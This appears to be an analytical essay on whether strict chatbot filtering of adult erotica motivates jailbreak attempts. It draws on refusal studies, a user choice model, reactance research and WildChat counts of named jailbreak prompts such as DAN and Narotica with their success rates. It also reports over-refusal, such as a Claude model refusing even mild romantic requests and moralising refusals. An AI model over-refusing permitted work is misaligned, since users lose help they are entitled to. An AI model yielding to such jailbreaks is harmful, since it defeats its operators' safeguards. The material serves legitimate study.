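# Does restrictive content filtering on chatbots create an incentive to jailbreak them?

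## What are content filters and jailbreaks, and what exactly is the question?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes its replies with a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Without further training, the model can continue nearly anything, including instructions for a crime or an explicit sex scene. Companies that offer chatbots to the public therefore use content filters, meaning any methods of withholding content. Some users try to get around these filters, which is called jailbreaking. They do so for various reasons, including to obtain erotica. The question is whether a company that refuses sexual material to adults who may lawfully read it gives many otherwise harmless people a reason to attack its safeguards.

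### How a chatbot withholds content

Much of the filtering happens inside the model. After a model first learns from text, developers train it further on sample requests and graded replies until it is likely to decline certain requests. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal. This training gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a list of banned words. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites earlier work in which rephrasing a request changed whether the model refused, although the content stayed the same.

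The tendency also does not exactly match the developer's intentions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes the behaviour it wants in the Model Spec, a long public document of rules and worked examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's production models do not fully follow it, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because no training can cover every situation. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also trained its models to give "safe completions", which provide whatever part of an answer is acceptable instead of a flat refusal.

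In addition to this training, the company or an app's developer often starts a conversation with written instructions, hidden from the user, that tell the model how to behave. A maker of homework software might tell it to avoid romance. OpenAI wants its models to rank its own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. Developers and users may override OpenAI's defaults but not its hard rules.

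A service can also run a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. The classifier can check the user's message before the model receives it, or the model's reply before the user sees it. OpenAI runs such checks during conversations with its GPT-Live voice models, and the system can interrupt a reply partway.

A classifier block can look like a refusal to the user, but the model may have had no part in it. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles embedded in stories, gives an extreme case. The provider's filter blocked 585 of 600 prompts to Claude Fable 5.1, and the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered. No filter blocked any of the 600 prompts to GPT-6 Astra. The difference between a block and a refusal matters for jailbreaking because a user can argue with a model that declines. Jordan logged classifier blocks separately, reasoning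 that nothing in the conversation can change them.

### Attempts and successes

A jailbreak attempt is a message written to make a chatbot produce content that its service has set it to refuse, whether or not the message works. The success rate is the share of attempts that work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs Claude, forbids jailbreaking without the company's permission, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid circumventing its safeguards.

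Most published figures on jailbreaking don't cover erotica. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to elicit harmful assistance, and its fixed set of test attacks covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. Getting a chatbot to write an explicit love scene it would otherwise refuse is jailbreaking in the ordinary sense, but tests of this kind don't measure it.

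Measured success rates also depend on whether they count single attempts or a series of attempts. In tests with attackers that adapt from turn to turn, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists all *n* attempts, which is a much harder standard than a per-attempt rate. If each attempt worked 10% of the time, independently of the others, a user who made ten attempts would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

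Whether a message counts as a jailbreak attempt also depends on intent. Someone who asks about contraception, is refused and rephrases the question has not tried to get around any rule, because the rule allowed the question. In a company's logs, the second message may look just like an evasion. Anthropic cautions users that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation of its policy.

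### Which sexual content is at issue

Companies restrict some kinds of sexual content more than others, and information about sexual health is among the kinds they restrict least. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) uses a blunt question about intercourse as a worked example and marks a refusal to answer it as a violation.

Companies differ most over romance and erotica between fictional adults, including erotic roleplay, which is interactive sexual fiction in which the chatbot plays a character. Anthropic prohibits all sexually explicit content, including erotic chats. OpenAI's usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026 contain no such blanket ban, though its 2025 Model Spec barred the model from writing erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts. At the time, the company was exploring ways to offer erotica to adults.

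Sexual images of real people made without their consent differ because they harm someone who never took part in the conversation. Both companies forbid these images, as well as sexual content involving minors, including in fiction. Sexual content involving minors is the only content that OpenAI's model must never produce, whatever the circumstances. Enforcement is also different, and OpenAI (2025) describes using blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

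The incentive question concerns lawful adult content, mainly erotica and erotic roleplay between fictional adults. Sexual health content is a borderline case because filters sometimes block it by mistake. The question excludes abuse material, because the case for refusing it does not depend on whether permitting it would reduce jailbreaking.

### How strict is a filter?

Strictness is the share of requests of a given kind that a service refuses or blocks. The figure depends heavily on which requests testers send and what they count as a refusal.

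For *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025), Huiqian Lai compared four models' replies to 20 sexual or romantic requests in April and May 2025. There were five requests at each of four levels, from a shared sunset to graphic description. Lai also asked eight informational questions about sexuality and four unrelated questions for comparison. Each reply to the 20 requests was scored from 0, for a complete rejection, to 4, for direct or strongly implied sexual activity.

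The models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 requests, even the merely romantic ones, in much the same words each time. OpenAI's GPT-4o played romantic scenes but steered away as the requests became more explicit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash complied at the two lower levels, gave mixed results at the third and refused all five graphic requests. One mildly suggestive request scored 0 with Claude, 1 with GPT-4o and 4 with both Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese company's model. DeepSeek-V3 was also erratic. Several of its replies promised to keep things respectful and then described intimate acts, a pattern Lai calls performative refusal.

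The study used only twenty prompts, newer models have replaced all four it tested, and its evidence on DeepSeek is slightly inconsistent. Lai quotes DeepSeek's reply to prompt 11 as an example of explicit engagement but lists its score as 1, and presents the reply to prompt 13 once as a flat refusal and once as the main example of refusing and complying together. The gap between Claude and the other models does not depend on these inconsistencies.

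However, a program that searches for common refusal phrases could count DeepSeek's replies as refusals, even though the user got much of what they wanted. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) uses this kind of keyword matching to separate refusals from warnings in six models' replies, and the labels agreed with a human check 94% of the time. Agreement would probably be lower for erotic roleplay, where a model can decline in character and then continue the scene.

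Repeating each prompt also helps, because the same model can accept a request once and refuse it the next time. *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with GPT-4o and an earlier Gemini model, 2.0 Flash Experimental. On average, Gemini accepted 54% of the sexual prompts and GPT-4o 37%, which agrees with Lai's ordering of the two companies. Acceptance was much lower for more explicit prompts. Both models accepted one mild prompt in 90% of trials, but Gemini accepted one explicit prompt in only about 7% of trials and GPT-4o never accepted it. Either company's filter could therefore look strict or lax, depending on the mix of mild and explicit prompts tested.

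Strictness about sexual content is also hard to adjust by itself. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) tested three of Google's Gemma models, which are open-weight, meaning that users can download, run and alter them. Unmodified, they refused 55%, 75% and 80% of the sexual items in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. The researchers then altered the smallest model to refuse sexual requests more often. Its refusal rate for those requests rose from 55% to 95%, but its rate in the health category also rose, from 10% to 70%.

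The other complication is that the layers of a filter can change independently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August 2026 updates to ChatGPT, reports how often successive models avoided producing disallowed sexual content on deliberately difficult prompts. The score was 0.836 for GPT-5.5 Instant, 0.989 after that model's May update, 0.970 after its June update and 0.914 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took these measurements without its system-level safeguards, and for Sol it reports an additional safeguard to keep graphic erotica from reaching users. The model alone therefore became less reliable at withholding erotica between June and August, but the service as a whole may not have. The scores don't measure behavior in ordinary traffic, and they track how often a model avoids disallowed output, which differs somewhat from how often it refuses requests.

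Strictness can also change without an announcement. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models every two weeks to repeat encyclopedia text on 421 social topics. Overall refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending on the system, but they changed over time. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion. Any comparison of jailbreaking before and after a published rule change has to account for such shifts.

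A strict filter also refuses some requests that the service's own rules allow, which is called over-refusal. Researchers measure it with prompts that look unsafe but are harmless. In August 2026, Jordan tested six models on several collections of such prompts and found that the models now refuse few of the prompts in the classic collections. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) describes the scoring for FalseReject, another benchmark of this type. A judge model classifies each reply as direct refusal, safe partial compliance or full compliance, and only direct refusals count against the model being tested.

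Such benchmarks are not specific to sex. Over-refusal looks like a small problem for plain medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models questions in nine languages, and the highest overall rate of explicit refusal was 0.44%. Refusals are much more common when the text itself is explicit. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) had models label themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence, and on average the models refused 44% of the requests. Graphic violence was the main reason, but the models also often refused passages about sexual activity, even though sexual behaviour was one of the subjects of the original research.

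### Four claims that need separate evidence

Some link between filters and jailbreaks holds by definition. Where a service refuses nothing, nobody can jailbreak it. That is true of any rule whatever, and it gives a company no guidance on whether to refuse more or less. The open claims concern a service that already refuses some sexual content and begins to refuse more of it. Stricter rules might raise:

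- (a) motive, in that more people want to get round the filter, or want it more strongly;
- (b) the number of jailbreak attempts;
- (c) the number of attempts that succeed;
- (d) the risk from other content, since some jailbreaks work across topics.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 10,000 requests for erotica a week, and one refusal in ten leads to a single jailbreak attempt.

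| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for erotica | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Strictness | 20% | 90% |
| Refusals | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Jailbreak attempts (10% of refusals) | 200 | 900 |
| Success rate | 50% | 5% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 100 | 45 |

Under the strict filter, jailbreak attempts rise more than fourfold and successes fall by more than half. Attempts rise because more users are refused; a refused user is no more inclined to jailbreak than under the lenient filter. A researcher might conclude that strictness had provoked people or that it had worked, depending on whether they saw only the attempts or only the successes.

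The result depends on the assumptions. With 900 attempts, any success rate above about 11% would produce more successes than there were under the lenient filter. If four-fifths of the people who wanted erotica left for another service, 2,000 requests would remain, and users would make 180 attempts to get past the strict filter, fewer than before.

Claim (d) can also conflict with claim (c). A company that cared only about how much erotica its chatbot produced would choose the strict filter in the table, but one that worried about what its users were learning might give more weight to the 900 attempts, even though 855 of them failed.

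## Why might a stricter filter lead to more attempts, or to fewer?

In the hypothetical comparison of a lenient and a strict filter, one refusal in ten led to a jailbreak attempt under both. In practice, that share probably depends on the filter. Someone who expects a jailbreak to fail has little reason to write one, and someone who can get the same scene from another chatbot has even less. In a simple model of the user's choice, a stricter filter could lead to more attempts, fewer or none, even if what users want stays the same.

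### When is an attempt worth making?

Suppose a service has just refused someone's request for erotica. Let v be how much that person values the content, p the chance that a jailbreak would succeed, and c the effort it would take, on the same scale as v. An attempt gains the user p·v − c on average. The user makes the attempt if this exceeds the value of the best alternative, which might be another chatbot, a published story or doing something else. If the alternative has no value, an attempt is worthwhile whenever v exceeds c/p.

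A stricter filter refuses more people, so more people have to decide whether to attempt a jailbreak. But if the company also improves its enforcement, p falls and c rises, and a smaller share of the refused users find an attempt worthwhile. The total number of attempts rises or falls depending on which change is larger.

The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand users ask for erotica, and its worth to them (v) is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each filter refuses a random selection of these users. The last column gives the number of attempts if every user also has an alternative worth a fifth as much as the erotica (0.2v).

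| Filter | Users refused | p | c | Attempts, no alternative | Attempts, alternative worth 0.2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 200 | 0.6 | 1 | 167 | 150 |
| Strict, but as easy to evade | 900 | 0.6 | 1 | 750 | 675 |
| Strict and harder to evade | 900 | 0.3 | 2 | 300 | 0 |
| Strict and robust | 1,000 | 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the lax filter, an attempt is worthwhile if v exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.67. About 83% of users value the content more than that, so about 167 of the 200 refused users try. If the company refuses 900 users and changes nothing else, the same share try and attempts rise to 750. If evasion also becomes harder, v has to exceed 2/0.3, or about 6.67. Only a third of the refused users value the content that much, so attempts fall to 300. Under the robust filter, v would have to exceed 40, and nobody tries because no user values the content at more than 10.

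Attempts can therefore rise and then fall, sometimes abruptly, as a company tightens its filter. With 900 refusals and an effort of 2, there are 300 attempts when p is 0.3, 180 when it is 0.25 and none when it is 0.2. A company that moves from a lax filter to a moderately strict one could see attempts nearly double and wrongly conclude that tightening the filter further would also backfire. Successes can fall even when attempts rise. The lax filter lets through 100 jailbreaks (60% of 167), while the strict filter that is harder to evade lets through 90.

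A permissive alternative service reduces attempts most where jailbreaking was barely worthwhile to begin with. If the alternative is worth 0.2v, a user attempts a jailbreak only when (p − 0.2)·v exceeds c. Under the lax filter, this raises the minimum v from 1.67 to 2.5, and attempts fall only from 167 to 150. Under the harder strict filter, the minimum rises to 20 and all 300 attempts disappear. How many refused users move to permissive services is an empirical question, but even a mediocre substitute could prevent many attempts.

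Two of the simplifications affect how to interpret real data. Filters don't refuse people at random, and a lax filter may refuse mostly the users who most want explicit material. If each filter refused the most motivated users first, the lax one would produce 200 attempts and the strict one that is harder to jailbreak would produce 333, which is similar to the pattern with random refusals. Counting messages instead of people makes a bigger difference. If every try takes the same effort and has the same chance p of working, anyone who finds the first try worthwhile will continue until one works. That takes 1/p tries on average, so the 167 users under the lax filter would send about 278 messages and the 300 under the strict one about 1,000. Most people would lower their estimate of p after a few failures and stop, but a log of messages could still show a steeper rise than a count of users.

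Users decide based on what they believe p to be, and that belief may be out of date. A robust filter could therefore attract many attempts until its reputation spread. If the choice model explained everything, attempts would then dwindle, and refusing more people without changing p or c would not affect the share of refused users who attempt a jailbreak. A rise in that share would be a sign that the model leaves something out.

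### Does a refusal make people want the content more?

The choice model treats v as fixed, but according to the theory of psychological reactance, which Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, a restriction can raise it. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* describes reactance as a motivational state that people experience when something threatens or removes a freedom, and that drives them to restore it. For a chatbot user whose request is refused, a jailbreak would be the most direct way to restore it.

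In the invented example, mild reactance has a modest effect on attempts. If refusal raised v by a fifth for everyone, attempts on the harder strict filter would rise from 300 to 400. Attempts on the robust filter would stay at zero, because v would have to more than quadruple before anyone found a 5% chance worth the effort.

Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, tested whether censoring a message makes people want to hear it more. They told psychology students at the University of North Carolina to expect a taped speech. It would argue either that police had no place on university campuses, which students generally disagreed with, or that mixed dormitories benefit university life, which they generally accepted. The experimenter then announced that the students would not hear the speech because a group had objected to it. The group was either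 the YM-YWCA, which students liked, or the John Birch Society, a far-right organisation they disliked. Half of the students also heard that the objectors had just finished a two-year study of the subject, which made them seem more expert.

In seven of the eight combinations, the students wanted to hear the speech more than a control group did. Their average ratings were between 4.8 and 5.9, on a scale from 1 (wanted to hear it very much) to 21 (very little). Their attitudes also tended to move towards the view in the speech, although nobody had heard it. In the eighth combination, a liked and apparently expert group blocked a speech that the students already disagreed with. Those students wanted to hear the speech less than the control group did, with an average rating of 13.9.

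A person who has just asked for an erotic scene wants the content, unlike the students in the exceptional case. If the result carries over, a refusal from even a well-liked company with real expertise in safety would make that person want erotica more. But it may well not carry over. The students rated their desire on a questionnaire and had no way to get the tape, so the experiment can't show how much effort they would have made. The experimenter had also promised them the speech minutes earlier. Reactance concerns freedoms that people believe they have, so a user who has never been able to get erotica from Claude may not feel any loss when Claude refuses.

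Experiments with age ratings and content warnings give the idea mixed support. *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) reviews earlier studies, most of which found that a restrictive label made films, games or music more attractive. A 2003 meta-analysis cited in the paper found a small average effect of 0.21 for children and adolescents. The effect was 0.25 for male participants and practically zero for female ones, and attraction to labelled material peaked at around age 22. Gosselt and colleagues suspected that even this small effect was exaggerated, because many of the experiments paired a brief description of a film with a prominent warning, sometimes in bold capitals between asterisks.

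They therefore showed 657 Dutch pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, the full covers of real DVDs or games with ratings symbols at their normal size. The effect disappeared, with the products' average attractiveness on a ten-point scale at 6.00 without an age symbol, 6.02 when the pupil was old enough and 6.01 when the pupil was too young. The 270 pupils who scored highest on reactance and sensation seeking showed no effect either. Symbols warning of violence, sex and abusive language made the products slightly less attractive to the younger group.

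This is good evidence against the idea that any sign of disapproval makes content tempting, but it is weaker evidence about refusals. Gosselt and colleagues suggest that the symbols may have been too insignificant to make anyone feel a loss of freedom. A refusal takes up the whole reply and withholds the content, which makes it closer to the cancelled speech.

Later work on reactance has mostly dealt with persuasion. Findings about how reactance affects persuasion had been inconsistent when *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies, with 10,658 participants, on health messages that use controlling language. Because a health campaign tries to change what people choose, while a content filter removes the choice, the size of an effect in one setting is a poor guide to its size in the other.

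A filter that applies to everyone may also provoke less reactance than one that singles people out. In a study led by Grace Truong, a graduate student at the University of British Columbia, participants paid more attention to pictures of everyday objects after learning that the objects were forbidden to them. The objects' appeal dropped sharply when they were forbidden to a whole group. Most refusals of erotica result from a rule for all users of a service. An adult whom an age check wrongly classes as a minor has a more personal grievance and, by this reasoning, would be more tempted to get around the filter.

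Chatbot users do object to losing things. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, a protest by users who wanted to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o. Posts with strong language about lost choice were more likely to make claims about users' rights, but no more likely to express attachment to the model. This looks like reactance, though the users were losing a whole model and responded by complaining publicly. Some of the anger that a stricter filter causes may likewise lead to protests or cancelled subscriptions rather than jailbreak attempts.

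Reactance should be strongest just after a service withdraws something it used to allow, and weak at a service that never allowed it. A cleaner test comes from economic theory. Boissonnet and Ghersengorin's *Grabbing the Forbidden Fruit* models people whose desire shifts towards substitutes for whatever a restriction has removed. Removing an option that a person wasn't going to pick changes nothing in ordinary choice theory, but in this model it can reverse the person's choice, and such reversals identify the effect. The equivalent for chatbots would be users who had never asked for sexual content and began to seek it after a ban. A rise in attempts among people who used to get erotica and now can't is much less informative, because ordinary choice theory predicts it even without reactance.

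### Jailbreaking for its own sake

Some people attack a filter without caring much about the content behind it. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave (*Summon a Demon and Bind it*, 2023). The participants included security researchers, professors, an artist and a cannabis farm inventory worker. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described getting absorbed for an hour or two without having meant to start.

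Several interview participants treated jailbreaking as a game with a goal set in advance, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. They wanted to win rather than use the answers, and one participant set such challenges for friends and family. Others hoped to expose weaknesses before someone exploited them, to find work in the field, or to gain attention online, where one participant's post reached about 100,000 people. Participants mentioned pornographic output mainly as a fault to discover or a danger to children, and hardly ever as something they wanted for themselves.

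In the choice model, these people value the attempt itself. Most of those who weren't professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Someone who wants a love scene would see that afternoon as a drawback, but for a hobbyist it may be the main attraction. Improving a filter could therefore increase such attempts, because harder puzzles are often more enjoyable.

The wording of a refusal may also provoke people to attempt a jailbreak. In October 2025 the data scientist Max Woolf asked several models for erotica as a test and got an unusually pointed reply from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, including an emphatic claim that its values were genuine. Woolf remarked that if anything the reply gave people more incentive to try to jailbreak the model, "just to see what happens". Woolf tried once more, failed, and stopped. This reaction illustrates the motive, but a single case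 does not show how common it is.

We can't learn that from the interviews either. Inie and colleagues recruited the people most active in public discussions of jailbreaking, and defined the activity they studied as non-malicious. Someone who privately wants erotic roleplay and is embarrassed about it would not have appeared in their sample. The participants are probably typical of people who invent and publish jailbreaks, but those people may be a small minority of jailbreak users.

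After a success, a person who wanted to beat the filter will probably stop there and take a screenshot or move on to another model, while a person who wanted the erotica will probably continue the scene, often for a long time, and use the same method again the next day. People who enjoy the challenge are also likely to be drawn to new and well-defended models. Inie and colleagues report that people exposed failures within hours of each major company's release of a new model, which fits the challenge motive. This finding doesn't show whether a stricter rule about sexual content would attract the same people as a new model does.

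### Refusals that seem mistaken or moralising

Many users would hesitate to break a rule they consider reasonable. This reluctance is another deterrent to jailbreaking, but it disappears if the user thinks the refusal was a mistake. A novelist who asks for a tender scene between a married couple and receives a warning about inappropriate content may feel entitled to try again by other means. A company that tightens its filter is likely to refuse more harmless requests, so the additional refusals may be the ones users find least legitimate.

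A refusal's tone can add to the grievance. Refusals carry moral judgements, as Dai and colleagues point out, and some openly criticise the request. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) discusses people who turn to chatbots for emotional support and receive a scripted refusal. Some called the experience "arbitrary" or "unsettling", and described having to fight the system to get empathy. Distressed people may take a refusal harder than someone looking for entertainment, but erotic roleplay with a familiar character can also be emotional, and an abrupt refusal may feel like a personal rejection.

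It is less clear that a better explanation would reduce jailbreaking. Dai and colleagues cite user studies in which people generally preferred refusals that gave reasons and offered alternatives, but people can prefer such a refusal and still not accept it. In the censorship experiment, the students' opinion of the censor's reasons did not explain their reactions. Students whose interest in the speech fell rated those reasons no better than students in the other conditions with the same censor, whose interest rose. Worchel and colleagues concluded that justifying the censorship would not have helped. Offering alternatives may matter more than giving reasons. If a chatbot won't write an explicit scene but offers a good romantic one, the user gives something up by spending the evening on jailbreaks instead, as with the alternative worth 0.2v.

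Repeated refusals may have an effect that a single one does not. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a paper on refusals due to uncertainty, notes that little research has examined how often users encounter refusals, although earlier experience with a system can shape trust in it. People may forgive an occasional refusal from a chatbot that is usually helpful. Or they may be more likely to take it for an error than if the chatbot always declined, which would make its rule clear.

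A company could test whether perceived mistakes drive jailbreak attempts by comparing how users respond to refusals of requests its rules allow and requests they forbid. If perceived mistakes are the main cause, users should persist more after wrongful refusals, and correcting those refusals should reduce evasion even if explicit erotica stays off limits. The company could also randomly vary the tone of its refusals without changing which requests it refuses. Fewer attempts after the less moralising version would suggest that moralising prompts some of them.

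### Inconsistency rewards another try

A model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) found hundreds of pairs of nearly identical opening messages in public chatbot logs where the same model refused one and answered the other. Some of the messages were exact duplicates.

Resending a message takes a few seconds, so c is close to zero and even a small p can justify another try. An earlier Gemini model accepted one explicit prompt 7% of the time, and at that rate ten independent tries would give a user about an even chance of getting through. A user who gets through this way once also learns that a refusal isn't final. Kireyev attributes one of the study's estimates, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, to users who retried refused requests, although that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from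 zero.

A strict filter can be very consistent, down to the wording of its refusals, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in Lai's test. A user would then soon see that resending the request was pointless. But according to *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, repeating a refusal word for word leads to a dead end where the user either escalates or stops. A chatbot might do better to give the same decision each time but vary how it responds to the person.

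If inconsistent filtering leads people to attempt jailbreaks, many attempts will repeat the refused message with little or no change. Attempts should be most common where a model's decisions are least predictable, which may well be at a moderate level of strictness. Making decisions more consistent should then reduce attempts, even if the service refuses the same share of requests.

### One person's prompt serves many

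People share prompts that get past the filter, so not every user has to find their own. Inie and colleagues describe a loose community on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack whose members borrow and adapt each other's ideas. Even professional testers relied on Twitter to build their collections. Copying a published prompt takes little skill or time.

Sharing jailbreaks could undo much of what a robust filter achieves. In the invented example, none of the 1,000 refused users tries to get past the robust filter, because an attempt takes an effort of 2 and has a 5% chance of working. Suppose that one hobbyist, motivated by the puzzle rather than the erotica, finds and posts a prompt that works 30% of the time and takes an effort of only 0.5 to use. An attempt is now worthwhile for anyone who values the content above 1.67, even with no interest in the puzzle. Attempts rise from zero to 833 and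 successes from zero to 250.

A stricter filter may also encourage people to share jailbreaks. If a service refuses nearly everyone rather than a few people, many more users will be looking for a way around the filter, and anyone who posts one will get more thanks. Someone had complained to one of Inie's participants that publicising jailbreaks was turning jailbreaking into a new passion.

The effect may not last, because companies update their models and a method that works one day may fail the next. If users are sharing methods, a company should therefore see many accounts send very similar messages within a short period, and far fewer after it blocks that method. The wording would vary much more if users were responding separately to their own refusals, and blocking a single method would make less difference.

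### Deterrence

The effort of jailbreaking is already a deterrent, and punishment can add to it. A company can suspend the account of someone who breaks its rule against jailbreaking, so the user faces an expected penalty equal to the chance of suspension multiplied by the value of the account.

Suppose that each attempt carries a 5% chance of losing an account worth 10 on the same scale, for an expected penalty of 0.5. Under the strict filter that is harder to evade, v now has to exceed 2.5/0.3, or 8.33, and attempts fall from 300 to 150. Under the lax filter they fall only from 167 to 150, so the strict filter no longer produces more attempts than the lax one. The same penalty has more effect under the strict filter because a jailbreak is less likely to work, which makes the expected gain smaller.

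Users differ in how much they would lose if they were banned. A paying customer with years of saved conversations, or someone who depends on the chatbot for work, has good reason to be careful, while someone with a free account can often open another within minutes. The threat's effect also depends on whether users expect to be banned, so a company that bans people quietly may deter only those it has banned. The threat doesn't affect someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

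Bans could deter legitimate questions. Rephrasing such a question can look like evasion, so fear of losing an account could stop people from asking about sexual health. Threats may also provoke the resistance they are meant to prevent. The #Keep4o study cites experiments in which people often resisted an overt, coercive threat more strongly than the same constraint when it arose passively. By that reasoning, a company would do better to make jailbreaks fail than to threaten the people who write them.

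Deterrence and displacement are easy to confuse because either could reduce jailbreaking. If users are leaving for other services, ordinary requests for erotica should decline along with jailbreak attempts. If they are staying but fear a ban, they should keep making ordinary requests and give up after a refusal. In that case, attempts should also fall soon after news of bans spreads, and fall most among users who value their accounts most.

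## How much jailbreaking is for sexual content?

Telling deterrence from displacement would require a record of what users asked for, what the chatbot refused and what the users did next. Companies hold such records but rarely publish them. The best public substitute is probably WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Prompts written for erotica make up about two-thirds of the uses of its most popular jailbreaks, but fewer than half of the people who used one of those jailbreaks used an erotica prompt. The share of all jailbreaking that is for sexual content is unknown, and some of the available sources overstate it while others understate it.

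### Sexual content in the WildChat logs

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 1,039,785 chatbot conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, gathered between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024. The researchers put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Anyone could use them free and without an account, after consenting twice to the collection and possible publication of what they wrote.

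The logs come from models that OpenAI has long since replaced. OpenAI has also rewritten its rules, which forbade pornography at the time. What people want from a chatbot has probably changed less than the models have.

OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for harmful text, flagged 6.05% of users' messages, and 88.51% of the flagged messages were sexual. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12%. Only 3.73% of messages were flagged by both, but when the researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most did contain harmful text. Sexual content was less dominant in Detoxify's results, which identified explicit sexual content in 4.81% of messages, obscenity in 2.95% and insults in 2.80%.

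The 88.51% figure doesn't measure the sexual share of jailbreaking. Zhao and colleagues break the moderation tool's results into harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A request for malware or a fraudulent email may not fall into any of these categories, so the total would leave out many of the requests that worry security researchers. A flagged message also isn't necessarily a jailbreak attempt, since the tool is likely to flag a request for a sex scene even when the user hasn't tried to get around the filter.

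### Seven popular jailbreaks

Many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of prompts that people had posted online. Zhao and colleagues picked out the seven most prominent and counted the uses and users of each, which gives the average number of uses per user.

| Prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.82% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.83% |
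| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.34% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.91% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.78% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.42% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.16% |

The prompts Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan have names that suggest erotica, and they account for 6,470 of the 9,845 uses, or 66%. Do Anything Now, or DAN, is a general-purpose jailbreak that has ChatGPT play a character without rules. Names are an imperfect guide to what people wanted. Some DAN users presumably wanted erotica, and a few Narotica users may have wanted something else, since that prompt is supposed to lift every other restriction too.

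The erotica prompts account for a smaller share of users than of uses. Of the 1,297 users in the table, 593 (46%) used one of the three erotica prompts, although anyone who tried several prompts is counted more than once. DAN had by far the most users, but they averaged only about 4 uses each. Narotica's 211 users averaged about 18, so they produced 40% of the uses despite being 16% of the users. If they had used Narotica only as often as DAN's users used DAN, the erotica prompts would have made up 51% of the uses in the table instead of 66%.

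So few people could produce so many attempts because a user generally has to paste a jailbreak again at the start of each new conversation. Someone who reads erotica every evening can add dozens of uses to the count without ever looking for a new way past the filter. The gap between Narotica and DAN would make sense if many of DAN's users tried it for the challenge and soon moved on. DAN's low success rate may also have put people off. But success rates can't fully explain how often people reused a jailbreak, because NsfwGPT worked slightly more often than Narotica and its users averaged fewer than six uses.

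The success rates imply that the three erotica prompts produced about 81% of all the successes in the table, but this may overstate their share. Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if at least one of the two classifiers flagged the chatbot's reply. This works reasonably well for erotica, which the classifiers are built to recognise. If DAN produced a politely worded guide to fraud, both classifiers might miss it, and the attempt would count as a failure. DAN's true success rate may therefore be well above 16%. The rates also pool results from before and after a model update in June 2023 that was followed by a sharp fall in harmful replies.

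Even if every use was in a separate conversation, these prompts appeared in under 1% of the conversations, and their users account for at most 0.6% of the IP addresses. The count leaves out less popular prompts and jailbreaks that people wrote for themselves. Someone with an unusual goal is more likely to need a custom jailbreak, so counting only the most-copied prompts may overstate the share of jailbreaking done for common goals such as erotica.

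### How often people asked for erotica without a jailbreak

Far more people asked for erotica than used one of these prompts. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a language model to classify the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat. It labelled 34% as requests for fiction and 10% as sexually explicit. About nine in ten of the explicit conversations were also labelled fiction, which included roleplay and fan fiction as well as original stories.

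The true explicit share is probably a little higher. In a sample of 300 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, the model flagged only 69% of the explicit ones, and 84% of those it flagged were explicit. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the estimate from 10% to about 12%, though the sample is small.

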